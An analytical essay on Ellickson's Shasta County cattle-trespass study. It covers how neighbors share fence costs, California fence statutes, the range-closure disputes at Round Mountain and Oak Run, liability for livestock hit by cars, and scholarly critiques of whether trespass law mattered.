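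Materials for a new four-strand barbed-wire fence cost about $2,000 a mile, and contractors charged at least as much again for labor and overhead. People almost always built their own fences instead, which took time but much less cash. Ellickson found only one rancher, and no ranchette owner, who admitted to hiring a contractor, and the county's Farm Advisor, Walt Johnson, could not name any fence contractors.

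These prices show why ranchers fenced their home pastures and left the mountains open. Suppose 200 cattle graze a square ranch of 2,000 acres for six months a year. At $7 per animal unit month, a fence is worth $8,400 a year to their owner. The boundary is about seven miles long, so a contractor would charge about $28,000, and the fence would pay for itself in under four years, before interest and repairs. Now suppose 100 cattle spend five months a year on 30,000 acres of leased forest. A fence there is worth only $3,500 a year, but it would have to be about 27 miles long and would cost about $110,000, which would take 31 years to recover. These examples are illustrative, but they fit what Ellickson found. Cattlemen with permanent ranches in the grasslands and foothills almost always fenced the boundary, and he did not learn of anyone who had fenced the boundary of a forest pasture.

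Barbed wire also needs constant repair. Summer heat loosens it, winter cold pulls it tight, and a deer that fails to clear the fence may snap the top strand with its hoof. Posts rot, and trees, bulls and cars break through. Wagoner, the former supervisor, estimated that a man working alone could inspect and repair about two miles a day. Another rancher, Owen Shellworth, thought he spent a quarter of his working hours on fences, including his corral fences.

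Ranchers tended to use at least four strands of wire, although a "lawful fence" needs only three. Al Levy, who owned one of the largest ranches, used five on a long stretch of his boundary but four on the cross fences between his own pastures, which he also maintained less carefully. The extra spending on the boundary protected his own herd, since an animal that got through a gap there might be lost, while one that got through a cross fence would still be on his land.

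### Dividing the cost

In *Order Without Law*, Ellickson reported that neighbors share the cost of a boundary fence in rough proportion to the livestock on each side. A neighbor with no animals owes nothing. Suppose a mile of fence costs $4,000, and one neighbor has 90 cattle and the other has 30. The first has three quarters of the animals and pays $3,000, and the second pays $1,000. Because the proportion is only rough, neighbors with herds of similar size can split the cost equally and avoid arguing over whose count is right.

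Neighbors who build their own fences don't need to exchange much money. If the labor is worth about as much as the materials, one can buy the wire and posts and the other can do the work, so each contributes half. Coombs decided that the three-strand fence between his ranch and Ed Donaldson's was inadequate and persuaded Donaldson to add a fourth strand with him.

The historian Peter Karsten (1998) summarized the book's findings somewhat differently in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*. He wrote that ranchers and ranchette owners split the cost of new fences in open range, while in closed range the rancher paid the whole cost of keeping his cattle out of a ranchette owner's shrubs and garden. If the kind of range determined the shares, the law affected who paid, even if it did not affect whether anyone built the fence. This would count against Ellickson's claim that neighbors ignored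 the law.

But Karsten also wrote that the parties almost always behaved the same way in open and closed range, which is hard to reconcile with that contrast. The number of animals on each side may explain the contrast. In either kind of range, a ranchette owner with only shrubs and a garden to protect owes nothing under the proportional rule, while one who keeps a few cows or horses owes a share. A better test of whether the law mattered would compare fences in open and closed range with similar herds on each side.

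Neighbors handled repairs less formally. Karsten reported that they rarely mended a fence together and never billed each other for the work. Each did what he thought he ought to do and expected the other to do his part in time. Neighbors kept track of repairs in the same mental account they used for eaten grass and borrowed help. This suits repairs because they are small and frequent, whereas a new mile of fence is a large expense that neighbors may face only once in decades.

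The norm did not protect people from a cattle owner who ignored it. The ranchette owners who fenced out Frank Ellis's herds paid the whole cost, although nearly all the cattle were his. Ellis built one fence at his own expense, but only under political pressure.

### The law on sharing fence costs

Section 841 of the California Civil Code covered this matter. It dates from 1872, and the legislature had not amended it by the time of Ellickson's interviews. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1404* (2013), the section made neighbors equally responsible for maintaining the fences between them, unless one of them chose to leave his land unfenced. If he later enclosed it, he had to refund a just portion of the dividing fence's value at that time.

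The committee's analysis cites an 1894 decision, *Bliss v. Sneath*, in which the state Supreme Court explained this duty as an implied contract. A landowner who uses a neighbor's fence benefits from it and so must pay for it. The Shasta County norm rests on a similar idea, but neighbors there measured the benefit by counting animals. The statute divided the cost equally between any two owners who had both enclosed their land.

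Section 841 may not have governed most fences in Shasta County, because an older act on lawful fences was still in force there in 1933. Under that act, quoted in *Meade v. Watson* (1885), an owner who later used an existing fence to enclose his land had to pay half the value of the shared stretch. *Gonzales v. Wasson* observed that this fixed half would conflict with the "just proportion" in section 841 if the older act applied throughout the state, but it was in force in only some counties.

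One cattle owner in Shasta County sued another under the older act half a century before Ellickson's interviews. The plaintiff in *Reusche v. Milhorn* (1933) had built a division fence because each side's cattle were grazing on the other's land. He was entitled to half the cost, but he had to sue twice to get it. In the first suit, the trial judge made A. J. Milhorn pay only a quarter because his wife also had an interest in the land. In the second, the judge ordered the wife, Pearl Milhorn, to pay another quarter, $91.33, which implies that the whole fence cost about $365. She appealed on technical grounds, and the California Supreme Court ruled against her.

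So at least one rancher in the county knew the law well enough to go to court over a fence. But few such suits led to published decisions. The Senate committee's staff noted in 2013 that the last published California case to cite section 841 was from 1964, and inferred that many landowners settled fence disputes themselves or went to small claims court. This is weak evidence about ranchers in Shasta County, because it covers the whole state and most small claims leave no published decision. It also doesn't show whether some neighbors there mentioned the statute while they bargained.

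The California Legislature's *Good Neighbor Fence Act of 2013* replaced section 841 of the Civil Code. Under the act, a court presumes that adjoining owners benefit equally from the fence between them and owe equal shares of the reasonable cost of building, maintaining or replacing it. An owner who plans to spend money on the fence must give the neighbor 30 days' written notice, with the estimated cost and a proposal for sharing it. If the neighbor shows that an equal share would be unjust, the court can reduce or eliminate the neighbor's share. The court must consider whether the burden is far out of proportion to the benefit, whether the fence costs more than it adds to the value of the land, whether payment would cause hardship and whether the project is excessive. The presumption and the notice requirement were still in the California Civil Code's *Section 841* (2023).

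The new section no longer exempts an owner who leaves his land unfenced. The committee's staff thought judges still had enough discretion to excuse such an owner. The bill's sponsors were thinking mostly of cities and suburbs, where nearly 95 percent of Californians live and people usually expect a fence between two houses. The act does not apply to publicly owned land, and federal agencies owned 42 percent of the land in Shasta County when Ellickson wrote.

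The table shows how the norm and both versions of section 841 would divide the cost of the same $4,000 mile of fence. The first amount in each pair is the share of the owner with 90 cattle.

| Neighbor's land | Norm | Section 841 in 1982 | Section 841 since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed, with 90 cattle | $2,000 / $2,000 | $2,000 / $2,000 | $2,000 / $2,000 |
| Enclosed, with 30 cattle | $3,000 / $1,000 | $2,000 / $2,000 | $2,000 / $2,000, unless a court finds this unjust |
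| Unfenced, no animals | $4,000 / $0 | $4,000 / $0, until the neighbor encloses his land | $2,000 / $2,000, unless a court finds this unjust |

When neighbors have equal herds, the norm and the 1982 statute produce the same payment, so those who split the cost equally could be following either. The two rules require different payments when both owners keep cattle but one has many more. If a small rancher pays $1,000 when the law would let his neighbor demand $2,000, the norm saves him $1,000 at his neighbor's expense. Since 2013, the small rancher has also been able to argue in court that he benefits too little from the fence to justify an equal share.

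Fences are a stronger test of the norms than most trespasses. A rancher who absorbs the loss of some grass may simply think that $10 or even $100 is not worth a dispute, but a new fence can cost thousands of dollars, and the neighbors have to agree on their shares before they start work. In closed range, the law and the trespass norm both make the cattle owner responsible, so good behavior there does not clearly show that people follow the norm instead of the law. Unequal payments for a fence between two herds are better evidence, because section 841 would have required equal payments.

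### Efficiency or fairness

An economist would ask whether the sharing rule leads neighbors to build fences worth more than they cost. Suppose that over its lifetime the $4,000 fence is worth $50 for each animal beside it. It is worth $4,500 to the owner of 90 cattle and $1,500 to the owner of 30, or $6,000 in all, so they should build it. If they share the cost in proportion to their herds, they pay $3,000 and $1,000, and both gain. If they split it equally, at $2,000 each, the owner of 30 would lose $500 and will refuse unless the other offers to pay more.

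Equal shares can also lead neighbors to build a fence that costs more than it is worth. If the fence is worth only $30 per animal, its total value is $3,600, less than its $4,000 cost. The owner of 90 cattle would still want it under an equal split, because he would pay $2,000 for a benefit of $2,700. Under the proportional rule he would have to pay $3,000, so he would not propose it. The neighbors could avoid both mistakes by bargaining over each fence, as Coase imagined, but following a customary rule is less trouble.

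Centner and Griffin, who studied the economics of fence law, likewise concluded that some statutory rules for sharing fence costs may be inefficient. Their test was whether those who gain from a rule could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. They also argued that a preference for making neighbors fence cattle out may stop making sense as more land goes to uses other than ranching. The spread of ranchettes in the Shasta foothills was such a change.

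The proportional rule also seems fair. The owner with more cattle gets more protection from the fence, and his animals are more likely than his neighbor's to stray if there is none. Charging him more fits the common ideas that people should pay for what they receive and answer for the risks they create. A ranchette owner without livestock gets free protection for his garden, but most residents thought a cattle owner should keep his animals out of it anyway, so they had little reason to charge the ranchette owner.

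Yngvesson argued that ranchette owners had less power than ranchers because most were newcomers with weaker ties to county officials. If the ranchers had simply imposed a rule that suited them, it would probably make ranchette owners pay something. But a rancher who needs a fence for his own herd can't credibly threaten to leave it unbuilt, so he may be unable to make his neighbor contribute and have to pay the whole cost. In that case, the rancher's weak bargaining position would explain why the ranchette owner pays nothing, without any appeal to efficiency or fairness.

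The proportional split between two ranchers fits both explanations, and Ellickson's evidence does not separate them well. A better test would be a breeder with 30 registered cows beside a rancher with 90 ordinary ones. The breeder might gain more from the fence, because a stray bull could spoil a year of valuable calves. If they still split the cost by herd size, they would be following a simple rule that people accept as fair, even though it did not match what the fence was worth to each of them.

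## Why do residents fight over a law they ignore?

Closing the range hardly changed how neighbors in Shasta County dealt with stray cattle, but proposals to close it set off some of the county's fiercest political fights. Residents circulated petitions and packed a hearing room over whether they could legally bill a neighbor for grass his cattle ate, even though they never sent such bills.

Anyone who wanted a closure had to draw up a petition naming the territory, gather signatures, for which there was no minimum, and send it to the Board of Supervisors. The board's staff then drafted an ordinance and announced a public hearing, which usually gave opponents time to circulate a counter-petition. According to Ellickson, the cattlemen were good at defeating closures. The board approved 16 between 1946 and 1972, but most covered only land on the edge of Redding. The one large closure in the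 countryside east of the Sacramento River came in the mid-1960s, after mountain cattle began to appear in large numbers on Highway 44, the main road from Redding to Mount Lassen. The board closed a strip three miles wide along 12½ miles of the road.

### Round Mountain, 1973

Three traditionalist operations caused the trouble at Round Mountain. Paul Totten leased about 30 square miles of timber company forest each summer, and his cattle found a path from the forest to John Woodbury's unfenced 60-acre alfalfa field. When Woodbury telephoned, Totten was slow to drive them back, and they soon returned. Ward Kearney managed several hundred cattle for Arthur Cooley, a Redding physician, and let them drift down from national forest land into the ranchettes and onto Highway 299. Bob Moquet, whose family had long been in the area, ignored complaints. He believed a cattleman had a divine right to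 turn his herd loose in the mountains in summer. He and Kearney both thought that people who objected to stray cattle should fence them out, so they rejected the norm that an owner is responsible for his animals.

Early in 1973, Woodbury began meeting with Steve Mattingly, a modernist who raised registered Galloway cattle and feared that Moquet's crossbred bulls would breed with his cows. With a few longtime residents, they drew up a petition to close a seven-by-eight-mile rectangle around the hamlet that included all of the organizers' land. Seventy-two people signed it. In March, Mattingly mailed it to John Caton, the area's newly elected supervisor, who lived on a ranchette nearby and shared many of the cattlemen's values. Caton offered to mediate and asked the petitioners to wait a few months. That summer, mountain cattle got into Woodbury's alfalfa more than a dozen times.

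Few people came to the hearing on December 3. Woodbury and two others spoke for the closure. Cooley, the only significant speaker against it, pleaded economic hardship and won little sympathy. No one from the county Cattlemen's Association appears in the minutes. The board voted 4 to 1, with Caton in the majority, to close all 56 square miles.

Most cattlemen soon regretted staying away. They named the area "Caton's Folly", and Caton understood the criticism. Over the next decade, he persuaded the board to reject all further petitions to close range in the foothills northeast of Redding. The board's staff also began to notify the Cattlemen's Association whenever a petition came in.

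### Frank Ellis and the Oak Run petition

The fight at Oak Run in 1981 and 1982 was perhaps the most heated in the county's history, and Frank Ellis alone provoked it. Ellis, a rancher and real estate broker, was 58 when he bought a 2,500-acre ranch two miles west of the hamlet of Oak Run in about 1973. He also leased federal land west of the ranch. In 1978 he persuaded the absentee owners of the area's largest ranching estate to hire him as manager, which gave him control of another 20 square miles. He bought hundreds of cattle on credit and hired a crew to tend them.

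By 1981, Ellis was running two to three thousand cattle at large, in a county where 200 was a large herd. Almost all the other cattlemen in that part of the grasslands and lower foothills kept their cattle fenced in. Ellis's pastures did not connect, so his men drove the herds across other people's unfenced land and let them graze there.

Informal sanctions were weak against Ellis. A rancher who relies on his neighbors for help with fences or controlled burns can lose that help if he offends them, but Ellis had hired hands. Most of the land his cattle invaded belonged to speculators who, if anything, liked having the brush eaten down. The people he bothered most were ranchette owners who had recently moved in and had little to withhold from him. Gossip did not affect him. The ranchette owners also appealed to the directors of the Cattlemen's Association, without success. The cattlemen were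 willing to use only informal pressure, and their president, Bob Bosworth, did not think it would work on Ellis.

Ellis's cattle were also a nuisance and a danger on the roads, which gave many more people a grievance. Drivers sometimes waited up to an hour while his men moved cattle along the highway, and vehicles hit his animals on the Oak Run Road about half a dozen times. In the spring of 1981, Caton and the Animal Control Officer, Brad Bogue, raised the problem with him. Caton threatened to support a closure unless Ellis fenced a dangerous three-mile stretch of the road. Ellis promised to build the fence but did not do so that summer.

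Some of Ellis's opponents wanted to keep trying mediation, but Doug Heinz, whose lawsuit against Ellis was still pending, drafted a petition without consulting all of them. It proposed closing 96 square miles, an area wide enough to take in everything Ellis controlled. The closure would have nearly tripled the area of closed range in the northeastern foothills. The petition blamed "one rancher" for abusing the open range law, without naming Ellis. Heinz and his allies collected 42 signatures and delivered them to Caton in late November.

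Caton publicized the petition immediately, which gave its opponents about two months to organize. He showed it to Wayne Thompson, who raised sheep on a small scale along the Oak Run Road, and Thompson had his neighbor Larry Brennan draft a counterpetition. Brennan was the horse breeder who had lost seven tons of hay to Ellis's cattle, but he still helped defend the open range. Thompson gathered 146 signatures, mostly from Oak Run residents. A third petition, from the leaders of the Cattlemen's Association, had only 24 signatures, but many were from well-known ranching families. Ellickson thought Heinz's temper and lack of roots in the area had cost him support.

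Caton also reminded Ellis that his own position would depend largely on the fence. Before the hearing, Ellis's men finally put up three miles of five-strand barbed wire, which may have cost as much as $10,000. Most of it stood on speculators' land, where Ellis had been grazing his cattle for free. The threat of a closure had persuaded him to act after his neighbors' opinion had failed to. But the fence mainly helped motorists, because Heinz and other ranchette owners lived between it and Ellis's ranch, where his cattle could still reach them.

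The hall was full on February 2, 1982. Six people spoke for the closure and 13 against it. Jeff Marotta, a ranchette owner on Heinz's side, said he knew they would lose when he saw "all those cowboy hats". Ellis stayed away, and only one speaker mentioned him by name. Ellis's business was failing. He had expected beef prices to rise, but they had fallen. His banks had begun to repossess his cattle a week or two earlier.

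The other supervisors said they would defer to Caton. He recommended leaving the range open, but said that if the trouble continued, the board should consider closing the four square miles where most of the complaining ranchette owners lived. The board unanimously rejected the petition. Its chairman, a rancher, asked Bosworth to meet with Ellis, Heinz and the animal control officials, but the meeting never took place.

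Within days, Heinz moved to a house he had built in Redding. In May, Ellis moved his family to a farm 100 miles south. As he left, he ordered his men to destroy the three miles of fence.

Both men had known at the time of the hearing that they were about to leave. Ellickson took this as support for the widely accepted theory that people who don't expect to deal with each other again are less likely to settle a dispute themselves and more likely to turn to courts and politicians. The theory fits the last months of the quarrel better than its beginning, since nothing suggests that Ellis planned to leave in 1979, when his cattle first broke into Heinz's field. His case does show how much harm one large owner can do if he doesn't care what his neighbors think. The problem ended when his creditors took the cattle, after the neighbors' sanctions and the board had both failed to end it.

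### Who pays when a car hits a cow

Cattlemen's main practical reason for opposing closures was that they believed a closure would make them liable for more of the damage when a vehicle hit one of their animals. They cared about this more than about liability for trespass. The Oak Run counterpetition listed "Limits of liability" as the first purpose of open range.

Highway collisions could cost a rancher far more than trespass. A stray that stayed for months might eat $100 worth of feed, and trespassing cattle seldom hurt anyone. Two insurance adjusters who often handled dog bites could together recall only one injury claim involving cattle, from a cow that had stepped on someone's foot. A collision, however, could kill the driver as well as the animal. Many of the large ranches near Redding were worth $1 million or more, but a $1 million ranch with a return of one or two percent brought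 in only $10,000 to $20,000 a year, so an uninsured owner who lost a serious injury case might have to sell land to pay.

The law on collisions was separate from the law on trespass and depended much less on whether the range was open or closed. In *Shively v. Dye Creek Cattle Company* (1994), the California Court of Appeal explained the rule and traced it to decisions made well before the fight at Oak Run. California law requires everyone to manage their property with ordinary care. In 1941, a federal appeals court applied this duty to cattle owners in open range. A driver had hit a cow on an unfenced highway between the creek where the cattle spent the day and the hills where they fed at night. The owners knew the road was busy and their cattle kept crossing it, and the court upheld a judgment against them. California courts endorsed the same rule in 1945 and 1953.

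In both open and closed range, a driver who hit livestock on a highway could recover damages only by proving that the owner had been careless. California's statute on highway collisions makes no distinction between the two, and under it a collision alone creates no presumption that the owner was negligent. Trespass victims in closed range, by contrast, had an automatic right to payment.

Ellickson concluded that rural residents exaggerated how much a closure changed the law on collisions. They seem to have applied their simple picture of trespass law to collisions, believing that the cattleman has the rights in open range and loses them in closed range. But a closure may still have made some difference. An owner in open range has no legal duty to fence his cattle in, so a driver must point to some other failure. In closed range, a driver can probably argue more easily that letting a herd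 wander unfenced beside a busy road is careless.

Even a judge could overestimate how much open-range law protected ranchers. In the *Shively* case, a couple driving at night in Lassen County, another northern open-range county, hit a company's black Angus bull lying on Highway 44. Vehicles had hit the company's cattle 21 times over the previous few summers, including once the night before. The trial judge dismissed the couple's suit, reasoning that the open range law would be "meaningless" if a rancher had to keep grazing cattle off the highway. The California Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal. It held that the law excused the company from fencing in its cattle but not from taking other reasonable precautions. The couple had suggested several, such as hiring more herders or moving the cattle's water, feed and salt away from the road.

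Insurance probably made a closure matter even less. The adjusters who settled trespass claims in the county looked for carelessness and mostly ignored range boundaries, which was the right approach to a highway collision. If they handled collisions the same way, a closure would have barely changed what a rancher's insurer paid. A rancher with too little coverage for a serious injury would still have had reason to worry. Traditionalists were the most exposed, because their cattle were the most likely to be loose near a road. The standard grazing lease used by the agent for many of the timber owners also required the rancher to reimburse the landowner if the animals led to a claim against the landowner.

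In some states the cattlemen's belief would be correct. An Oregon appeals court ruled that a ranch in open range owed no duty to two people whose car hit its cattle on an interstate highway in 2019, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Open range law shields Eastern Oregon ranch from cattle collision lawsuit* (2024). Drivers there have a strong reason to want the range closed, and some ranchers also want it closed. John Ward, an Oregon rancher, was already campaigning to close some range when he hit a cow on a state highway near Ashland, High Country News reported.

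Ellickson reported that an exaggerated fear of liability to motorists made traditionalists reluctant to run cattle at large in closed range. A farmer who wanted fewer mountain cattle in his fields therefore had good reason to seek a closure, even if he never intended to claim damages. Woodbury never asked the traditionalists for money. In 1973, cattle came into his alfalfa almost every week. Many of the mountain lessees later gave up their leases, and by the early 1980s he had only a couple of trespasses a year. The petitioners had wanted this kind of result, though the closure may not have been the only reason the lessees left, because cattle prices were also poor.

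The same belief gave supervisors their power over a man like Ellis. Even on open range, he was liable for intentional trespasses and for handling cattle carelessly on the road. He wrongly thought he could legally herd his animals onto any unfenced land, so he probably overestimated how much a closure would hurt him.

### Lawsuits against motorists

Some traditionalists who would not have sued a neighbor over grass did sue drivers. According to Yngvesson, who drew on Ellickson's 1991 book, Moquet and his brother filed many small claims seeking payment from motorists who had killed their cattle. Ellickson regarded Moquet as a deviant from local norms but did not find these suits entirely out of place, because the defendants, mostly truckers, were "strangers from another subculture".

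Ellickson found that neighbors absorb losses because they expect favors in return. A trucker who kills a cow while passing through the county will probably never be able to return a favor, and gossip in Oak Run can't hurt him. Small claims court also let a rancher pursue a few hundred dollars cheaply, without hiring a lawyer.

The Moquets are weak evidence of a general rule about suing strangers, because Bob Moquet also ignored his neighbors' complaints and may just have been quarrelsome. But at least one other open-range rancher made similar demands. The owner of the Dye Creek company regarded his cattle as the victims of collisions and used a form letter to ask drivers to pay for the ones they hit. In 1968, long before the *Shively* collision, he also complained to his state legislators about losing cattle to hit-and-run drivers and asked the state to consider fencing the road.

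Ellickson thought the Moquets' suits "carried a lot of symbolic freight". They let the traditionalists test, and perhaps influence, a new judge's attitude toward their way of ranching. A judge who made a trucker pay for a cow would be accepting that the cow had a right to be on the road.

### What open range stood for

A closure was also a symbolic loss for cattlemen. It meant the board had officially found that an area was no longer "devoted chiefly to grazing", and so no longer cattle country. Mountain grazing was the old way of raising cattle, and traditionalists took pride in being able to recognize a cow at half a mile and sleep out under the stars.

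Cattlemen had reason to feel threatened. Ranchettes were spreading through the foothills, and the beef business was doing badly. A yearling sold for a quarter less in 1982 than in 1979, and the average American ate 78 pounds of beef in 1981, down from 96 in 1976. Some cattlemen feared they would not survive the industry's decline. In a passage from his book that Yngvesson quotes, Ellickson described the range battles as a contest between the old agrarian order and "an emerging urban rival" over "who has what place in the sun". Yngvesson agreed that status was at stake, though she also saw the battles as law at work in everyday life.

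*Order Without Lawyers*, a 1993 review essay on the book, attributes the disputes to the struggle between traditionalists and modernists. This explanation fits Round Mountain fairly well, since Mattingly was a modernist and the three main offenders ran cattle in the mountains. It doesn't fit Oak Run, where most modernists sided with the traditionalists. A closure was much less of a threat to the modernists' fenced herds, but modernists typically opposed any change that would make owners of stray cattle more liable.

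The symbolic explanation helps account for this solidarity, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the fear of lawsuits. Cattlemen did not turn out to defend the range at Round Mountain in 1973, although the closure there had the same symbolic meaning. The Oak Run counterpetition opened with practical arguments, first about limits on liability and then that grazing reduces fire danger, fertilizes the soil, controls predators and prevents erosion. But petitioners trying to persuade a county board may leave out their pride, so the wording of a petition is a poor guide to how much pride mattered to them.

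## How strong is the evidence that trespass law made no difference?

Readers have drawn three claims from the Shasta County study: that neighbors did not rely on trespass law to settle disputes over stray cattle, that closing the range did not change how people behaved, and that the county would have been just as orderly without any law. Ellickson's evidence is strong on how neighbors settled disputes and weaker on the effects of closures. He had no evidence on whether order would have survived without law, because everyone in the county lived under it.

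### How neighbors settled disputes

Ellickson learned of no trespass dispute that residents resolved differently because the land was open or closed range. Victims in closed range did not seem quicker to feel wronged or to retaliate than victims in open range. When he asked landowners why they had not pursued good legal claims, one said, "I don't like to create a stink," and another said, "I figure it will balance out in the long run."

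He named four weaknesses in these interviews. He spoke to only 28 landowners. He did not choose them at random, and he tried especially hard to reach the owners of the largest farms and ranches. The people he interviewed were probably older, wealthier, longer settled in the area and more active in community affairs than the average foothill landowner, and cooperative people were more likely to talk to him. He used no standard questionnaire, so nobody can count how many people gave the same answer to the same question. Finally, some memories were faulty, and he suspected that a few landowners had deliberately changed their stories to make themselves look better.

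Most of these faults would make the county look more neighborly than it was. Long-settled residents have the most reason to stay on good terms, and people who want to look good to a visiting professor will probably describe themselves as good neighbors. Frank Ellis, the least neighborly man in the study, declined to be interviewed. But Ellickson also sought out people who had suffered trespasses or fought over closures, and they should have been more likely than others to know and use the law. If even they did not rely on it, their neighbors probably didn't either.

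Ellickson concentrated on a small area and often heard several people's versions of the same event, which helped him judge whom to believe. He also checked their accounts against court files and outside informants. The best check came from the insurance adjuster who could not recall a rancher's trespass claim. The adjuster's company covered most of the county's ranchers, and he had no reputation as a good neighbor to protect.

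These checks cover only disputes that reached a court, an insurer or an official, so they can't show what neighbors told each other on the telephone. If a rancher reminded a caller that they lived in open range, the caller might have dropped the matter, and there would be no record of it. Both the Animal Control Officer and the Brand Inspector sometimes brought up the law when they mediated. The evidence is good that neighbors rarely enforced trespass law against each other, but it doesn't establish that they never mentioned or thought about it.

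### What closing the range changed

Only 14 of the landowners Ellickson interviewed owned land inside the area closed at Round Mountain in 1973, and a sample that small can easily miss a small effect. Suppose the closure had led one in ten landowners there to handle trespasses differently, for instance by asking for payment. A random sample of 14 would have about a 23 percent chance (0.9^14) of including none of them. If the closure had changed the behavior of only one in twenty, that chance would be 49 percent, and if it had changed the behavior of one in five, about 4 percent. The true uncertainty is greater, because the sample was not random and neighbors were often describing the same disputes. Ellickson's results make it unlikely that the closure transformed how people settled disputes, but he could have missed a modest effect.

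Lawsuits are an even weaker test because they were so rare. If a closure raised the rate of trespass suits around Round Mountain from one every 50 years to one every 10 years, the files for the eight and a half years between the closure and the interviews might well contain none.

The aerial photographs did not depend on anyone's memory. Ellickson hired a geobotanist skilled at interpreting such images, who found no differences in land use, across the boundary or over time, that cast doubt on the interviews. But the photographs covered only the western part of the boundary, and the earlier set was taken seven months after the closure petition reached the county supervisor, so some landowners may already have adjusted to the closure they expected. Crops were also so scarce in the county that even a large effect on farming would have been hard to see. And because the photographs could not show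 fences, the finding that closures left fences unchanged rests mainly on what people said in 1982.

A stronger design would have recorded trespasses, herds and fences every year, inside and outside the closed area, from well before the closure to well after it. Ellickson acknowledged that an ideal study would follow both areas over time. Without such a record, it is hard to separate the effect of a closure from other influences, such as the low cattle prices that may have helped spare John Woodbury's alfalfa.

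Ellickson wrote that closures reduce the number of loose cattle because traditionalists fear liability to motorists. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that a change in trespass law does not affect how people use resources. Letting fewer cattle roam is a change in land use, and it protects a farmer's alfalfa whether the rancher was worried about crop damage or car accidents. The two statements are compatible only if trespass liability is separated from everything else that a closure did, or that residents believed it did. Ellickson's finding is therefore about one rule within the closure, which as a whole did make some difference.

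Law might also shape norms too slowly for this comparison to detect. In a footnote, the review essay *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993) notes that Ellickson studied a mostly static situation, whereas Robert Cooter's research on land courts in Papua New Guinea followed custom and law as the economy industrialized. By 1982, cattle owners in most of California had been strictly liable for trespass for 67 years, and many ranchette owners had moved to Shasta from other parts of the state. The local norm that an owner answers for his animals closely resembles that rule, so people may have brought the norm with them from places where the law had helped to form it. A comparison across a boundary less than nine years old, within one county, cannot rule this out.

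### Whether order needs law

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing *Order Without Law*, took it to show that "law is unnecessary for order". David Friedman, reviewing it in *Reason*, read it more cautiously as showing that formal law is important and useful but less so than people generally believe.

The fieldwork supports at most the cautious version of the claim. Ellickson compared areas that had two different trespass rules but otherwise the same legal system. In both, people held legal title to their land, the state inspected cattle brands, and theft and assault were crimes.

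In *Order Without Lawyers*, the political scientist John Brigham argued that Ellickson had looked for law in too few places. The rarity of lawsuits was good evidence that neighborliness was working, but it did not show that law was irrelevant to the disputes. Brigham compared property law to family law, which is much easier to notice after a divorce. Property law determined who owned the grass a stray cow ate, and grazing leases made ridges and gulches legal boundaries. Law also created the county, whose supervisors could close the range.

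The end of Ellis's ranching business illustrates the point. The banks could repossess his cattle only because ordinary commercial law protects lenders, and the repossession helped his neighbors more than any trespass rule did.

Ellickson could accept nearly all of this. Yngvesson quotes him as saying that a close-knit group always has "foundational rules, legal or otherwise", which secure basic rights before its members begin to deal with each other. These rules include bans on murder and enslavement, and protection of property. The words "or otherwise" leave open whether a state has to supply them. Ellickson thought that people can deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, because they have strength, wits and an instinct to protect themselves and their kin, and that some property rights can arise without a state. The Shasta evidence can't settle how far people could secure these rights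 without a state, because the state was already protecting them there.

### Yngvesson's critique

Yngvesson argued that the law influenced victims even when they bore a loss without complaining. Open-range law treats few incidents as trespass. A ranchette owner who heard this from an official might conclude that the cattle in his garden were an ordinary nuisance of country life, not a wrong. Ellickson would count his silence as neighborly restraint, but Yngvesson thought the law had helped determine what he could complain about.

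Yngvesson also thought petitions, calls to supervisors and threats to close the range were legal action, even though they seldom led to court. Neighborly conduct might partly depend on them, since a cattleman who knew the supervisors could close the range had a reason to be polite. In her view, Ellickson gave too little detail about how an incident became a complaint, especially about what officials did to encourage or discourage it.

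Yngvesson's other main objection was that the residents were not equals. Ellickson defined a close-knit group as one in which informal power is widely spread and news of how people behave travels easily. Yngvesson asked who belonged to this group. It might include only the traditionalists, all the ranchers, both ranchers and ranchette owners, or even the county officials. At times Ellickson seemed to include the motorists who hit cattle. Unless he could say who belonged, he couldn't say which disputes his theory was meant to explain.

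Ranchette owners had weaker ties to county officials, and they found it hard to recruit one another or win over the modernist ranchers. If they put up with stray cattle because they expected to lose a fight, their restraint is poor evidence of cooperation.

Yngvesson's suggestion that trespass claims were too small to be worth filing also weakens the comparison between open and closed range. If suing over $50 worth of grass always costs more than it recovers, nobody will sue on either side of the boundary, whatever the local norms are, and the absence of lawsuits would be evidence only of the expense of going to court.

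Ellickson's work contains answers to several of these objections. If people had learned from open-range law to regard trespasses as harmless, victims would have been more tolerant in open range than in closed range, but he found no such difference. The ranchers' norm in open range was stricter than they believed the law to be, so they can't have learned it from officials who talked about cattlemen's rights. Yngvesson's explanation fits traditionalists such as Bob Moquet and Ward Kearney, who rejected that norm, better than it fits most of the ranchers Ellickson interviewed.

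Ellickson did not claim that officials were unimportant. He wrote that the law "starts to gain bite" once a victim goes beyond self-help and complains to the county. He also pointed out that victims knew they could lobby to change the law, whereas the farmer in Coase's example treated it as fixed. Yngvesson saw this lobbying as part of how neighbors kept everyday order, while Ellickson treated it as a remedy for the unusual cases in which other methods had failed.

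Ellickson's answer on inequality is only partly convincing. He acknowledged that relationships within a close-knit group could vary in how intimate and lasting they were. Ranchette owners also had some power over ranchers, who feared that an angry neighbor might kill their animals. But being able to kill a rancher's cattle is different from having influence over the county board, and it did not protect the ranchette owners from Ellis.

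In his book, Ellickson described what he called feedback loops between law and norms. As Yngvesson describes his account, legal rules can bring norms closer to the law, but not enough to make them match it everywhere. Law can also make informal cooperation easier. Secure title to land, for example, may help people remain neighbors long enough to return favors. People can also combine legal and informal methods, as residents did when they asked a supervisor to put pressure on a cattleman. But Ellickson held that trespass law in Shasta County had "no apparent feedback effects" on trespass norms.

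Yngvesson found this scheme unwieldy because, she thought, it treated law and neighborliness as separate spheres and then had to reconnect them. The scheme is also hard to test, because strong feedback could explain any norm that matches the law and weak feedback could explain any that doesn't. To be testable, the theory would need to predict when law will change a norm.

Yngvesson did no fieldwork of her own in the county. Her critique reinterprets the stories from Ellickson's interviews, so it shares their limits. She makes a good case against his claim that neighborly order there was "beyond the reach of law". She gives less reason to doubt that neighbors treated a stray cow much the same on both sides of the range boundary.

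### Tests in other settings

Researchers have tested liability rules elsewhere with methods that avoid some of these problems. Vogel (1987), in *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, used a regression to estimate how much farm production in California counties varied with closed-range laws between 1850 and 1877, after allowing for the other influences included in the analysis. With data from many counties, a regression can detect an average effect too small to notice in two dozen interviews.

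The legislature tended to close the range in counties where farming was spreading, so crop production there might have grown faster even without the change in law. The same doubt applies to KVPR's claim about the "No Fence" law of 1874.

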